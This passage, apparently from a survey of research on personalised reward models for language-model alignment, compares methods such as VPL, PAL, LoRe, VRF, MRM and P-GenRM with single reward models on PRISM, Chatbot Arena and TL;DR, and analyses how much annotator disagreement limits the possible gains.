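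Ryan's team split the data by person, with 40% of people for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing, which left 89 test users from Chatbot Arena and 378 from PRISM. They kept each person's conversations in time order and used the first 70% for context labels and the last 30% for test pairs. The median person has 7 pairs in the filtered Arena data and 22 in PRISM, so a personalised model has about five labels to learn from for a typical Arena user.

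### Results on the benchmark

For the single model, Ryan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama language models with the Bradley-Terry loss. They compared these with VPL, PAL and Group Preference Optimization (GPO). GPO uses a small network that takes numerical summaries of a person's earlier choices and predicts the next one. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with 95% confidence intervals. The "untrained judge" is the same Llama model without the fine-tuning, prompted to pick the response the person would prefer.

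| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 53.7% ± 4.1 | 52.8% ± 1.2 |
| GPO | 56.7% ± 4.1 | 56.5% ± 1.2 |
| VPL | 54.9% ± 5.7 | 58.2% ± 1.8 |
| PAL | 56.7% ± 5.8 | 54.2% ± 1.7 |
| Single reward model | 68.3% ± 5.5 | 64.3% ± 1.7 |

The single model's interval does not overlap with any of the others, although on Chatbot Arena it comes within half a point of PAL's. The Arena test is small. The percentages fit a test of 284 pairs, of which the single model got 194 right and VPL 156. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow. Their width is consistent with treating every pair as independent, but pairs from the same person share that person's topics and tastes. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. A lead of 12 or 13 points is still unlikely to be due to chance, though its true size could be several points higher or lower.

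The single model's lead also depends on the underlying language model. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the single model beat VPL on PRISM by only 3.4 points. Moving to the larger language model raised the single model's PRISM score by 2.6 points, left VPL's unchanged and lowered PAL's by 2.6. A better language model should help a personalised reward model too, so there may have been a problem with how VPL and PAL were set up or trained.

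### Describing the user in words

The same paper introduced SynthesizeMe, which represents each person by a written description instead of a hidden vector. For some of the person's labelled pairs, a language model predicts which response the person chose and writes a reason for the choice. SynthesizeMe discards the reasons that led to wrong predictions. It repeats this for ten random subsets of the labels and keeps the reasons that best predict other labels from the same person. The language model then condenses them into a short persona, and a second search picks the past choices most useful as examples. The persona and examples go into the reward model's prompt.

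The best version of SynthesizeMe raised the accuracy of an untrained 8-billion-parameter judge by about 8 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.4 on PRISM. When the judge had 70 billion parameters, each extra context label added about 0.8 points on Arena. More labels did not help in the same way on PRISM, perhaps because each person had only five or six conversations, so further labels often concerned the same topic.

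The benefit largely disappeared when Ryan and colleagues added the same descriptions to the fine-tuned single model, both in training and in testing.

| Fine-tuned model, 8 billion parameters | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| No user information | 68.3% ± 5.5 | 64.3% ± 1.7 |
| With persona | 67.3% ± 5.5 | 63.1% ± 1.7 |
| With persona and examples | 69.7% ± 5.3 | 62.7% ± 1.7 |

All of these changes fall within the intervals, and the one increase is four more correct answers out of 284. Accuracy rose in four of the twelve combinations of three model sizes, two datasets and two kinds of prompt, and the changes ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 1.4.

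One likely reason is that the personas mostly describe what users in general like, which the fine-tuned model had already learned from the pooled labels. PRISM's participants had each written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and the team used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each persona strongly matched such a statement. Personas from the largest Llama model were judged to match the person's own statement 56% of the time, but they also matched a random other person's statement 46 to 47% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, the model may also have had too little opportunity to learn how to use a persona, since only 4,169 of the 23,025 training examples came with one. On PRISM, more than half of the training examples had a persona, and accuracy still didn't improve.

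### Unequal training data

Supporters of latent-variable models can object that the single model had far more data. Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered datasets, with 23,025 examples from Chatbot Arena and 43,532 from PRISM. VPL, PAL and GPO need several labels from each person, so they could use only the filtered data. The whole filtered Arena set contains 1,338 pairs, so the single model had at least 17 times as many labels there, and at least 2.6 times as many on PRISM. Its training data also included the test users' context labels, but without recording who gave them.

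The networks also differed. The team adapted the language model's weights for the single model but froze them for PAL, which also had only two prototypes. GPO works from fixed numerical summaries. VPL adapted the language model when scoring new responses but not when reading the context labels. The team tried several groups of settings for each of the other models but only one for the single model, so the amount of tuning, at least, did not favour the single model.

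These differences matter because VPL and PAL both contain a single reward model as a special case. With the same labels and the same adaptable language model, either should come close to the single model even if all users had identical tastes, as VPL did in Poddar and colleagues' test with one type of user. For the same reason, posterior collapse alone can't explain the deficit. Some of the deficit may come from overfitting to a few labels, but most of it probably comes from the smaller training set and the weaker networks. Testing this would require training a single model on only the filtered labels, and the benchmark doesn't report that comparison.

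It's also unclear whether the filters keep the pairs that people disagree about. In both datasets each conversation has labels from one person, so we can't tell whether another person would have chosen differently. Ryan's team used disagreement between language models as a substitute, but language models can also disagree because two responses are about equally good. The single model scored 64% and 68% on the remaining pairs, which suggests that many of them aren't evenly contested. If the people likely to write each prompt were evenly split between the two responses, it would average 50%.

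The prompt may also give a single model information about the user. People in these datasets write their own prompts, and 92% of the filtered PRISM data comes from conversations with several turns. Someone who opens with a philosophical question and follows it up at length probably wants a different answer from someone who asks for a quick list. A single model can learn this link between prompts and preferences without knowing who the user is.

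*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a separate benchmark despite the similar name, controls more strictly for quality. The two responses in each pair are equally good in general and differ only in how well they meet one user's needs. Current reward models do poorly on it. The benchmark tests how well a model captures a user's needs, but it doesn't measure how often accounting for those needs would change the choice between two ordinary responses.

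The objection about unequal data doesn't apply to the results with personas, because the models with and without user information had the same unfiltered data, language model and training method. The extra information made no measurable difference. A supporter of latent variables could still object that the personas weren't trained together with the reward, whereas VPL's encoder is. The single model also has a practical advantage, since it can learn from someone who left only one label, and Chatbot Arena's original users left about 2.5 each. A developer with data like these would have done better with a fine-tuned single model than with any of the three personalised models as Ryan's team ran them. But the large gap on the benchmark is poor evidence that people's tastes are nearly the same.

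### A second run, and a stronger personalised model

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark with five runs per model and added a new personalised model, also called P-GenRM. The table shows the results at 8 billion parameters. Its figures after ± are standard errors, so they are not comparable with the 95% intervals above.

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | 58.1% ± 2.6 | 58.3% ± 0.7 |
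| PAL | 57.3% ± 2.5 | 56.7% ± 1.2 |
| GPO | 57.9% ± 2.2 | 57.3% ± 1.1 |
| Single reward model | 67.2% ± 2.1 | 63.3% ± 0.6 |
| Single reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% ± 2.0 | 62.8% ± 0.9 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% ± 1.9 | 65.3% ± 0.6 |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 scorings | 75.9% ± 1.7 | 68.1% ± 0.7 |

In Zhang and colleagues' run, the single model again beat VPL, PAL and GPO, by 9 to 10 points on Chatbot Arena and 5 to 7 on PRISM. Its advantage is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But they also trained the single model on the unfiltered data, so their run has the same imbalance and doesn't test its effect.

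P-GenRM, however, beat the single model. It is a language model that reads three of the user's past choices, describes what the user seems to want in the current situation, and turns this into a weighted list of criteria. It then scores both responses against the list. Its training began with worked examples from OpenAI's o3 model, continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for predicting the user's choice, and ended with harder cases. P-GenRM can also average several scorings. The last row of the table averages 16 scorings based on the user's own past choices and 8 based on those of similar users, whom the system finds by sorting people into 50 prototypes.

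When it scored only once, P-GenRM gained 5.5 points over the single reward model on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. At 70 billion parameters, the gains were 2.3 and 2.8 points. Some of the gain may come from reasoning rather than personalization, because P-GenRM reasons before it scores, which can help any judge, while the single model returns a number directly. The gains also depended heavily on extra training. After learning from o3's examples alone, P-GenRM scored 66.8% on Arena and 57.1% on PRISM, both below the single model.

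The obvious control is the same reasoning model, trained in the same way but without any user history. The team's closest experiment scored responses using only the histories of eight similar users. This version reached 66.9% on Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, about 6 and 8 points below the version that used the person's own history. So P-GenRM does use information about the individual. But the gap doesn't show how much that information improves on having no history, because someone else's history may make the model less accurate than none at all.

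A smaller experiment avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues asked o3, without further training, to predict choices in a 15% sample of PRISM. It scored 62.4% with no information about the user and 64.0% after first inferring a persona. It scored 66.2% when the prompt also included the user's stated requirements and the weights they gave to qualities such as factuality and creativity. Information about real people therefore raised the score here by about 1.6 to 3.8 points, and the larger gain required users to state what they wanted.

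The team also sorted PRISM users into groups by persona and averaged accuracy over the groups, so that small groups counted as much as large ones. On this measure, the 70-billion-parameter single model fell from 63.4% to 60.6%, while the smaller P-GenRM stayed at about 65%. This fits the earlier result from Chakraborty and colleagues that a single model serves minorities less well, but this drop is far smaller than the 28 points their simulated minority lost. The measure may favor P-GenRM somewhat, since the groups come from its method of sorting users.

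### PAL on real images and summaries

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on real choices between AI-generated images in Pick-a-Pic, before adding any colour filters. PAL scored 71.1%, against 71.9% for PickScore, a single reward model with about a billion parameters. PAL came this close while training only about 6 million parameters on top of a frozen image-and-text model, which is a gain in efficiency rather than a gain from personalisation.

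On newer Pick-a-Pic data that neither model had seen in training, PAL scored 70.0% and the other model 68.0%. Attributing those two points to differences between people would require comparing PAL with the same network restricted to one prototype. Chen's team remark that even a single prototype is enough to beat the previous best models, which suggests that the gain came from the design of the network. The data also left little to personalise, since people agreed on all 1,453 test pairs that more than one person had labelled.

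In their 2024 preprint, the team did report a one-prototype control for text, training PAL on the Reddit TL;DR summaries with the annotators' own labels. One prototype scored 61.4%, and versions with two to ten prototypes scored between 61.3% and 61.5%. The researchers who collected the data trained a single reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, which scored 65.8%. Fine-tuning a larger network therefore raised the score on these labels by about four points, while adding prototypes changed it by at most 0.1 points.

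In the version of the paper published in 2025, Chen and colleagues used Reddit summaries again, but this time the labels followed a rule. One group of annotators always "preferred" the longer summary and the other always the shorter one, whatever the real people had chosen. These are constructed users. The results for one and several prototypes show how much the labels matter:

| Labels on Reddit summaries | Version of PAL | One prototype | Several prototypes | Gain |
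|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, all annotators | Fixed ideal point, frozen language model | 61.4% | 61.5% | 0.1 points |
| Real, ten busiest annotators | Fixed ideal point, frozen language model | 59.3% | 59.7% | 0.4 points |
| Rewritten by length | Fixed ideal point, frozen language model | 50.0% | 52.9% | 2.9 points |
| Rewritten by length | Ideal point varies with prompt, frozen language model | 51.5% | 79.5% | 28.0 points |
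| Rewritten by length | Ideal point varies with prompt, fine-tuned language model | 60.0% | 92.8% | 32.9 points |

The drop in the gain from 33 points to almost zero with labels from real people may be due at least partly to the version of PAL used. The version that showed almost no gain on the real labels was the simplest one, and in the third row a similar version gained very little even though the two groups had opposite preferences by construction. The two versions used different language models and training losses, so the match isn't exact. Still, a model that barely detects a preference for length would probably miss subtler differences between real annotators. A convincing test would train the strongest version of PAL on the original labels, with one prototype and then with several.

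### Other data with stable identifiers

*PEBS* (2026) proposes a separate correction to a reward model's scores for each annotator, starting from a single model trained on PRISM. The 7-billion-parameter model learned from 1,113 people and reached 64.0% accuracy on pairs from 278 others who had supplied no training labels. A single model can thus predict strangers' choices well above chance, without the test users' context labels that were in Ryan's training data. The 7-billion-parameter model also scored about three points higher than one with 0.5 billion parameters, a larger gain than the just under two points that Lee and colleagues got on PRISM by replacing a single reward model with a factorized one.

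Researchers have few public datasets for gathering further evidence. According to *PEARL* (2026), PRISM is the only one that combines persistent user identifiers with preference profiles, numerical ratings and several candidate responses. Some new methods have not yet been tested on real people. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), which proposes training the reward model further at test time, reports results on constructed users from UltraFeedback-P and PersonalLLM.

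## The case for small gains from shared reward functions

A few recent personalised models have beaten the single reward model on data from real people, usually by one or two points. Their designers accept that earlier latent-variable models often did worse than a single model, and they blame how those models learned about each person. VPL, for example, infers a person's hidden vector from that person's labels alone, and a handful of conversations is too little data to describe someone's taste in detail. The designers of the newer models propose learning a few reward functions from everybody's labels and estimating only the weight of each function for each person.

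### How reward factorization works

In reward factorization, the reward for user $u$ is a weighted sum:

$$r_u(x,y)=w_u\cdot\phi(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

All users share the base reward functions $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$, and each user has their own list of $K$ weights, $w_u$. One neural network reads the prompt and response and outputs all $K$ scores at once. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability of a choice:

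$$P_u(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(w_u\cdot\Delta\phi),\qquad \Delta\phi=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$$

Suppose one base function rewards brevity and another rewards detail. The shorter response $y_1$ scores 2 points higher on brevity and 1 point lower on detail, so $\Delta\phi=(2,-1)$. A user with weights $(0.8,\,0.2)$ has a reward gap of 1.4 and chooses $y_1$ 80% of the time. A user with weights $(0.2,\,0.8)$ has a gap of −0.4 and chooses it 40% of the time.

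The idea comes from recommender systems, which predict a person's ratings from a large table of people and items by assuming that a few underlying factors explain most of the table. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe* that language models can produce far too many prompts and responses to list in such a table, so a network has to compute the factors for each new response.

LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so if every base function favours the same response, the model predicts that every user will prefer it. Badly estimated weights can therefore reduce accuracy only on pairs where the base functions disagree. PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), allows negative weights, so one function that rewards length can serve both people who like long answers and people who dislike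 them. But a bad estimate can then reverse the model's prediction even on a pair where everyone agrees.

Training fits the base functions and all the users' weights together by maximum likelihood. Shenfeld and colleagues explain that this can be unstable because the prediction depends on the product of $w_u$ and $\phi$. Many different combinations fit the labels equally well (doubling every score and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged), and training can settle on a poor one. PReF therefore starts from a singular value decomposition of the record of who chose what, which finds the main patterns in the choices, and then refines the result with a penalty on large weights.

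That starting step works best when several people label the same pairs. In PRISM, only one person labels each conversation, so we can't tell from the table which people tend to agree.

### Finding a new person's weights

As with PAL, only the weights need fitting for a new person. Each context label becomes a list of $K$ numbers, $\Delta\phi$, and LoRe chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{i}-\log\sigma(w\cdot\Delta\phi_i)$$

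PReF estimates a person's weights by logistic regression, which has no poor local solutions. After each answer, it searches for the pair of responses whose reward gap is most uncertain given the answers so far, and asks about that pair next. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 answers are enough.

Even $K$ weights may be too many to estimate from only a few labels. If a person supplies one label, the expression above is lowest when all the weight goes to whichever base function most favours the chosen response, which is an extreme description of the person. PReF's penalty shrinks the weights towards zero, where the model predicts 50% for every pair, rather than towards the weights of a typical person.

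Lee and colleagues make a similar criticism, that LoRe and PReF share reward functions between people but don't directly use other people's weights when estimating one person's weights.

### LoRe's results on real annotators

Bose and colleagues built LoRe on Skywork-Reward, an existing reward model. They kept its internal representation of each response, a list of 4,096 numbers, and trained only a linear layer that turns this list into the base scores. They trained the single reward model the same way, but with one output. The table gives average accuracy over seen and unseen users from 20 random splits of the data.

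| Dataset | Single reward model | VPL | PAL | LoRe | Gain of LoRe over single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 62.5% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 71.0% | 8.5 points |
| Reddit TL;DR, 100 labels per seen user | 60.0% | 62.9% | 64.5% | 65.6% | 5.6 points |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 labels per seen user | 63.7% | 63.1% | 64.1% | 66.5% | 2.8 points |

On PRISM, LoRe scored a surprising ten points above the single model for unseen users, with fewer than four labels from each. Its gain was smaller on TL;DR, even though each unseen user supplied 50 labels. The TL;DR gain halved when each seen user supplied 150 labels instead of 100, because the single model improved by 3.7 points and LoRe by only 0.9.

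### VRF's encoder and shared bases

Lee and colleagues designed Variational Reward Factorization (VRF) to use information from the whole population when estimating one person's weights. Like VPL, it has an encoder that reads the person's context labels. A language model turns the chosen and rejected responses into a list of numbers each. The encoder takes the average of the two lists, which reflects what the responses have in common, and their difference, which reflects the choice. From these it produces a bell curve with centre $\mu_i$ and width $\sigma_i$ in each of 64 dimensions.

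VRF combines the curves for all of a person's labels by multiplying them together. In each dimension, this gives

$$\mu_u=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2},\qquad \sigma_u^2=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

Labels with narrow curves count for more, and $\sigma_u$ shrinks as labels accumulate. Lee's team treat $\sigma_u$ as a measure of uncertainty from both few labels and varied tastes, but the formula directly captures only the number of labels. Ten conflicting labels give the same $\sigma_u$ as ten that agree if their curves have the same widths. Varied tastes can increase $\sigma_u$ only if the encoder, which reads each label separately, assigns wider curves to individual labels.

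Each base reward function also has a bell curve in the same space, which VRF learns during training. The closer a person's curve is to the curve for function $k$, the more weight that function gets:

$$w_{u,k}=\frac{e^{-d_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/\tau}},\qquad d_k=\tfrac{1}{64}\big(\|\mu_u-\mu_k\|^2+\|\sigma_u-\sigma_k\|^2\big)$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour the nearest curve. One part of the training objective pushes the base curves apart so that they represent different tastes. Another penalises differences between a person's curve and the mixture of base curves. VPL's penalty pulls every person's curve towards the same standard bell curve, whereas VRF's pulls it towards tastes learned from the population.

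### The variance-attenuated loss

VRF also changes the Bradley-Terry loss so that disagreement between the base functions makes a prediction less confident. It computes the weighted mean and variance of the gaps in the base scores,

$$\mu_\Delta=\sum_k w_{u,k}\,\Delta\phi_k,\qquad \sigma_\Delta^2=\sum_k w_{u,k}(\Delta\phi_k-\mu_\Delta)^2$$

and uses this probability in the loss:

$$P_u(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma_\Delta^2/8}}\right)$$

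In the brevity example, the user with weights $(0.8,\,0.2)$ has a mean gap of 1.4 and a variance of 1.44. The correction lowers the predicted probability from 80% to 75%. If the user had all their weight on one function, the variance would be zero and the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula would apply.

The correction never changes the sign of the gap, so it can't change which response a trained model ranks higher. It affects accuracy through training, where pairs with a large variance tend to produce smaller updates.

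### How VRF compares with the single model

Lee and colleagues trained VRF on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and averaged the results over five random seeds. On PersonalLLM's constructed users, VRF was the only personalised model that beat the single reward model overall.

| Model | Very diverse users | Moderately diverse users | Nearly uniform users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 90.4% | 91.1% | 94.7% |
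| VPL | 86.6% | 87.3% | 91.6% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 89.2% | 92.9% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 89.2% | 92.6% |
| PReF | 87.7% | 88.2% | 92.3% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 95.1% | 96.6% |

VRF's gain grows from 1.9 points to 4.9 as the users become more diverse. Even for very diverse users, the gain can't exceed 9.6 points, because the single model already gets 90.4% right. Each pair contains a user's highest- and lowest-scoring responses out of eight, and people with different tastes can often agree on such an easy choice.

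The gains on real annotators are smaller. The TL;DR figures are for 150 training labels per seen user.

| Model | TL;DR, seen | TL;DR, unseen | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 61.5% | 60.4% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 58.7% | 56.7% | 59.6% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 61.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| VRF | 63.3% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 61.6% |

Averaged over seen and unseen users, VRF scored 62.9% on TL;DR and 61.8% on PRISM, gains of 2.0 and 1.7 points over the single model. VRF's scores varied between runs by about ±1.1 points on TL;DR and ±0.3 on PRISM, so the PRISM gain is better established. LoRe scored 60.0% on PRISM, almost identical to the single model.

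VRF's small gain on PRISM depends on more than its shared set of reward functions. When Lee's team replaced the variance-attenuated loss with the ordinary one, accuracy fell to 58.2%, below the single model. Accuracy fell to the same level when they removed the term that keeps the base curves apart. When they used VPL's standard bell curve as the target for people's curves, VRF scored 60.2%, about the same as the single model.

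### Better probabilities with similar accuracy

A reward model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often people make each choice. When it gives a response a 70% probability, people should choose that response about 70% of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual rates. VRF reduced this error on PRISM from 0.084 to 0.027.

Two models can have the same accuracy and very different calibration. Suppose both are right on 62% of pairs, but one assigns a probability of 90% to every prediction and the other assigns 62%. The calibrated model has an average log loss of 0.66. The overconfident model's loss is 0.94, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50% every time.

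Calibration can matter in policy training, where inflated rewards outweigh the penalty for drift and push the policy further than the evidence justifies. A calibrated model could also help an assistant decide when to ask what the user wants. Calibration does not affect best-of-N selection if the ranking of responses stays the same.

Developers can often improve a single reward model's calibration without personalisation by dividing all its rewards by one constant chosen on held-out labels. This leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. A lower calibration error is therefore weak evidence that VRF models individual preferences better.

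### Larger language models

The gain might shrink with a larger language model, since a stronger single model could learn more from the prompt and responses alone. Lee and colleagues trained VRF on four sizes of Qwen3, using a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning than in the main experiment. Accuracy on PRISM was 60.9% at both 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, 61.5% at 4 billion and 61.6% at 8 billion. They didn't train a single reward model at each size, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the gain shrinks.

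Other results on PRISM give some reason to expect that a larger single model would catch up with VRF. The single model in *PEBS* gained about three points from a similar increase in size, while VRF gained only 0.7. If the single model in Lee's experiment improved by even two points, it would overtake VRF. But the two studies used different data and training, and P-GenRM's gain shrank with size on Chatbot Arena but not on PRISM.

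### Starting from typical weights

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the population more simply. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), learns starting weights that everyone shares and then adjusts them for each person. During training, MRM adjusts the starting weights by one step using 10% of a user's labels and tests the adjusted weights on the other 90%. It then updates the starting weights and the base functions to improve the test result, with more emphasis on users whose choices it predicts badly. For someone with no labels, MRM uses the starting weights and so acts as a single reward model.

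Cai's team compared MRM with a single model on the same Skywork-Reward representations, over 20 random splits. On PRISM, MRM scored 64.9% and the single model scored 64.4%. On TL;DR, MRM's lead was 1.0 point with 100 labels per seen user and 1.2 points with 150. MRM's best results are higher, at 65.3% on PRISM, but they also benefit from the better representations of a newer Skywork-Reward version.

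When the team fitted each user's weights separately, without learned starting weights, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, lower than the single model's. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' argument about estimating each person's preferences in isolation. Using two base functions instead of one helped slightly, but adding more did not noticeably help.

Some of MRM's half-point gain may come from better training of the shared base functions rather than from personalisation. On PRISM, the step size for adjusting a user's weights is 0.001, and the first step of the Adam optimiser moves each weight by about that amount. Unless the base functions produce very large scores, this would leave users with almost the same reward. However, accuracy rose when new users supplied more labels, so the adjustment seems to have some effect.

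### The same models in three studies

Cai's team also retrained VPL, PAL and LoRe, so three studies now compare these models with a single reward model on PRISM. The table shows how many points each model scored above or below the single model in the same study.

| Model | Bose and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| PAL | +2.4 | +0.7 | −2.9 |
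| LoRe | +8.5 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| VRF | – | +1.7 | – |
| MRM | – | – | +0.5 |

LoRe's large gain on PRISM disappeared in both later studies, and its gain on TL;DR shrank to half a point in the run by Cai and colleagues. Each team's method came first in its own study, so other researchers also need to test the gains from VRF and MRM. Both gains held up when averaged over several random splits, so one lucky split probably doesn't explain them, but a weak baseline still could.

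The teams probably prepared their data differently as well. Bose's and Cai's teams both tested Skywork-Reward on TL;DR without further training, but it scored 56.8% in Bose's study and 62.6% in Cai's.

### Borrowing from similar people

P-GenRM, the reasoning model from Zhang and colleagues, can also fill gaps in one person's data with the histories of similar users, although it doesn't use a weighted sum of reward functions. To group users, the team built prototypes by clustering numerical summaries of P-GenRM's written analyses of each person's preferences. They then adjusted each cluster's centre to help predict the choices of the users assigned to it.

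Even without information from similar users, the 8-billion-parameter P-GenRM beat the strongest baseline of its size, a single model with a written persona, by 2.9 points on Chatbot Arena. It also beat a plain single model with 70 billion parameters by 1.6 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.9 on PRISM.

Zhang's team then varied how many times P-GenRM scored each pair, and whose history it used.

| Scorings from the user's history | Scorings from similar users | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
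|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 8 | 0 | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 73.7% | 66.2% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 8 | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from scoring the same pair repeatedly. Scoring it 32 times using only the user's own history adds 2.9 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.3 on PRISM. With the total held at eight scorings, replacing half of them with scorings from similar users adds less than half a point on either dataset. With the total at sixteen, the same replacement adds about one point on Chatbot Arena and 0.8 on PRISM. These gains from replacement are no larger than about one standard error, so the benefit of using information from similar users is uncertain.

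Drawing on 16 similar users instead of 8 lowered P-GenRM's accuracy by more than three points on both datasets. The system gives equal weight to the user's own average score and the similar users' average, however many scorings each contains, so adding users didn't reduce the weight on the user's own scores. The added users were probably a poorer match for the user.

### Whether scarce labels explain the small gains

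P-GenRM's results support the view that personalised models need a minimum amount of data about each person. Zhang and colleagues trained it with different numbers of past choices per user and tested it on Chatbot Arena. It scored 59.8% with one choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The single model scored 67.2%, so P-GenRM did worse with one or two choices and better with three or four. The eight-point jump from two choices to three is oddly large, but one choice clearly wasn't enough.

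VRF's results suggest that extra labels soon stop helping. VRF gained 1.8 points on seen users in TL;DR, who supplied 150 labels each, and 1.4 points on unseen users in PRISM, who supplied about ten each. If scarce labels were the main obstacle, the gain on TL;DR should be much larger. Personal taste may matter little in the summary task, especially since the researchers who collected the labels trained the workers to follow a common standard.

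More labels also help the single model. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the single model improved by 1.4 points when the number of labels from each of TL;DR's 20 seen users rose from 100 to 150. The gain from those 1,000 extra labels was about 70% of what VRF added at 150 labels per user, and it didn't require recording who gave each label.

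## How much annotators disagree and the largest gain this allows

If people rarely disagree about which summary is better, a personalised model can't gain much on TL;DR, however many labels it has. How often people prefer different responses and how consistently each person keeps the same preference limit what any mixture or latent-variable model can add. The three views of the gain rest on different assumptions about these two quantities.

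### A ceiling for two types of annotator

Suppose two types of annotator prefer different responses on a share $d$ of the pairs and the same response on the rest. The smaller type makes up a share $m$ of the population. Each annotator follows their own type's preference with probability $c$ and goes against it otherwise.

On a pair where the types agree, knowing an annotator's type doesn't help. A good model of either kind predicts the shared preference and is right with probability $c$. On a contested pair, a model that knows the type is still right with probability $c$. A single reward model does best by predicting the larger type's preference, which is right with probability $(1-m)c+m(1-c)$. The difference is $m(2c-1)$, so over all pairs

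$$\text{largest gain}=d\cdot m\cdot(2c-1)$$

If the types disagree on every pair and are equally common, and people always follow their own type, then $d=1$, $m=0.5$ and $c=1$, and the largest gain is 50 points. Poddar and colleagues built two types of users from UltraFeedback and removed every pair on which the types agreed, so their data come close to this case. If the types instead disagree on 30% of pairs, the smaller type is 30% of the population, and people follow their own type 80% of the time, the largest gain is $0.3\times0.3\times0.6$, or 5.4 points.

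With more than two types, $m$ becomes the average share of annotators in the minority on a contested pair. The formula assumes that a single model can't predict the annotator's type from the prompt. If it can, the possible gain is smaller.

The best possible single model has an accuracy of $c-dm(2c-1)$, which is the share of labels that match the majority's preference. The ceiling on the gain is therefore $c$ minus this share. Researchers can estimate the share wherever several people label the same pairs.

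### Disagreement on three datasets

Dong and colleagues use the same reasoning to define the "room for personalization" in a dataset. They measured disagreement on three datasets, then compared eight methods on them. P-SOUPS has six simulated users. Their version of PersonalLLM has eight, each a single existing reward model rather than a blend. For TL;DR, they used the five real annotators who had labelled the most.

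| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | Match between majority vote and each annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | 51% to 59% |
| PersonalLLM | 87% | 16% | 33% to 93% |
| TL;DR | 49% | 27% | 81% to 87% |

The first column overstates how much PersonalLLM's eight users disagree. A pair counts as contested if even one user dissents, and on most contested pairs only one or two do.

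The last column shows the largest possible gain more directly. Because the simulated users are perfectly consistent, a personalised model could gain 41 to 49 points on P-SOUPS, depending on the user. On PersonalLLM, it could gain from 7 points for the most typical user to 67 for the least typical.

On TL;DR, the largest possible gain depends on how consistently annotators follow their own preferences, which Dong's team could not measure. If the majority vote matches 84% of labels, the middle of the range, the largest possible gain is 16 points when annotators always follow their own preferences. It falls to 6 points if they do so 90% of the time, and to zero if they do so 84% of the time, because all the apparent disagreement is then inconsistency. Each annotator's own label presumably counts towards the majority vote, which would make the match look somewhat better than it is.

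### Eight methods compared

Two of the eight methods ignore who is asking: an existing reward model used as it is, and a single reward model trained on each dataset. The other six use information about the annotator. They are VPL, GPO and these four:

- The identifier model puts the annotator's ID in the prompt.
- The individual models are separate reward models, one trained on each annotator's labels alone.
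- The user-embedding model, from Li and colleagues, learns a list of numbers for each annotator and feeds it into a shared reward model. It trains on each label twice, once with the annotator's own numbers and once with a generic set, so it also learns what people have in common.
- The retrieval method shows a language model the annotator's three most relevant past choices and asks it to predict the next one.

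The table gives the average accuracy with the largest training set for each dataset.

| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Single reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Identifier model | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Individual models | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| User-embedding model | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
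| Retrieval | 48% | 51% | 49% |

The gains were larger on datasets where annotators disagreed more. The user-embedding model beat the single model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on TL;DR. Dong and colleagues describe the methods other than retrieval as comparable on TL;DR, though the scores of those methods ranged from 59% to 68%. The four-point gain on TL;DR is also partly due to a weak baseline, since the existing reward model scored 65% without using any of the training labels.

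The user-embedding model ranked first on all three datasets. The individual models came second on the two constructed datasets, 6 points behind on P-SOUPS and 2 on PersonalLLM. On TL;DR they scored below the single model, which suggests that learning from other people's labels helped more there than having a separate model for each person. But the user-embedding model needed plenty of data. With only 1,000 training samples on P-SOUPS, it scored 55%, while the individual models scored 74%.

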